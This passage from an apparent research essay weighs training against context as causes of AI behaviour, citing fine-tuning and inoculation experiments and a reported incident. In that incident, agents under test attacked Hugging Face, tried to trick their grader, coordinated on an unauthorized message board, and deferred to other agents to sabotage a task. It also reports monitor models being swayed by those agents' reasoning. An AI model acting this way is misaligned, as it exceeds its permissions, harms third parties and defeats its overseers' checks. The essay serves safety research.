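A strict version of the persona view doesn't easily explain the result of that last prompt. If the model responds to what the instruction means, an instruction to avoid unexpected characters should make Hitler less likely. The models seem to have learned to connect the character with some of the prompt's words or its general form. Marks and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that post-training might create a simple mechanism that selects between personas. Such a mechanism could respond to superficial features. On that account, the character would come from pretraining, and fine-tuning would have created the rule for when it appears.

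Context alone does not explain behaviour well either, because its effect can depend entirely on earlier training. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers from models inoculated against insecure code, but not from the original GPT-4.1 or from models trained on secure code.

Because these experiments used SFT on small data sets, Dubiński and colleagues also ran tests that were closer to RL. In one, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. When GPT-4.1 had trained on another model's answers, 21.6 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned with the same prompt present at test time. When it had trained on its own answers, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and it showed no misalignment under similar prompts or the opposite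 prompt. This supports the idea that RL is less prone to the problem because the model generates its own data. But in a similar test, Qwen3-32B gained no clear benefit from training on its own answers.

Adding written reasoning to the training data also helped. In a version of the trivia experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the training prompt was 18.4 per cent after ordinary training on another model's answers. It was 3.1 per cent when the data included that model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted wrong answers. However, the rate was 6.3 per cent when the researchers used a reasoning model's answers but deleted its reasoning, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as the format or content of the answers.

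### Agents that left their test environment

Experiments on short questions are a limited guide to the behaviour of agents that work for hours or days. The best-known real case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI had given around 1,200 agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, and the agents looked for ways to trick the system that graded them.

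In one case from METR's excerpts of the agents' reasoning, messages from other agents seem to have changed an agent's decision. The agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently was persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. This would be expected if an agent works out its role partly from what it reads. But the same deference could have come from RL that rewarded cooperation between agents, or from a character learned from pretraining text, where people often give way to a group. The agent's written reasoning also may not fully explain why it acted.

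The investigators searched the records using AI models similar to those involved in the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, and that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called it "very credulous". These models had a different task and attacked nobody. This suggests that reading the agents' arguments may affect a model's judgement even when it has no test to pass, though affecting its judgement is very different from leading it to join an attack.

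We can't tell from this case how much the training contributed. All the agents worked in a similar setting, and many had access to the same messages, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to one week, although the agents' activity lasted about two months. After the attack, METR called for investigations into how agents' motives arise from training and deployment conditions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

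With that access, researchers could run the model as it was during the attack and a version from before the relevant RL, each with and without the messages from the board. If both versions rarely attacked anything without the messages, and only the later version attacked with them, neither training nor context would be the cause on its own. This would resemble the result for insecure code and Python strings. If the earlier version attacked as often as the later one after reading the messages, the RL would be a much less likely explanation. The experiment would need many long runs, since a rare early decision could change everything that follows.

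### The better guide for each situation

When a prompt is short and ordinary, the tendencies left by training are the better guide to behaviour, because little in the context would change them. The simplest way to measure these tendencies is to ask the trained model many ordinary questions. But a single line in a prompt can change behaviour a great deal if it resembles the training data, as the request for a Python string did. Someone who knows the training data can test for such cues, while an outsider would have to guess them.

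The context becomes more important over a long agent run, because its evidence accumulates while the starting odds stay the same. Enough consistent evidence can outweigh even a very strong trained tendency. How fast this happens depends on the weights, and a model could in principle learn to treat most of what it reads as irrelevant to how it should behave. In-context tests of the finished model are therefore valuable if they are long and contain the kinds of messages and failures the agent will meet. Tests on an earlier version are less useful, since post-training can change how a model extrapolates from its context, as it did for numerical functions. The results after production RL show that chat tests alone are not enough.

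When training continues, the gradient-training bias becomes the main concern, because each step can change both the model's default behaviour and its response to context. Hunter and colleagues found that examples in a prompt were a poor guide to the effects of SFT on an instruction-tuned model, so a trial run with real weight updates is safer. The trial needs the same prompts as the planned training, because changing them can change what the model learns from identical answers, as happens in inoculation. It also needs to be long enough, since a short trial could show almost no change. In the small models that Arora and colleagues fine-tuned, the prior moved abruptly towards the trained source once the amount of data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that inoculation becomes less effective over longer training, perhaps because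 the model gradually stops responding to the prompt as it did at the start.
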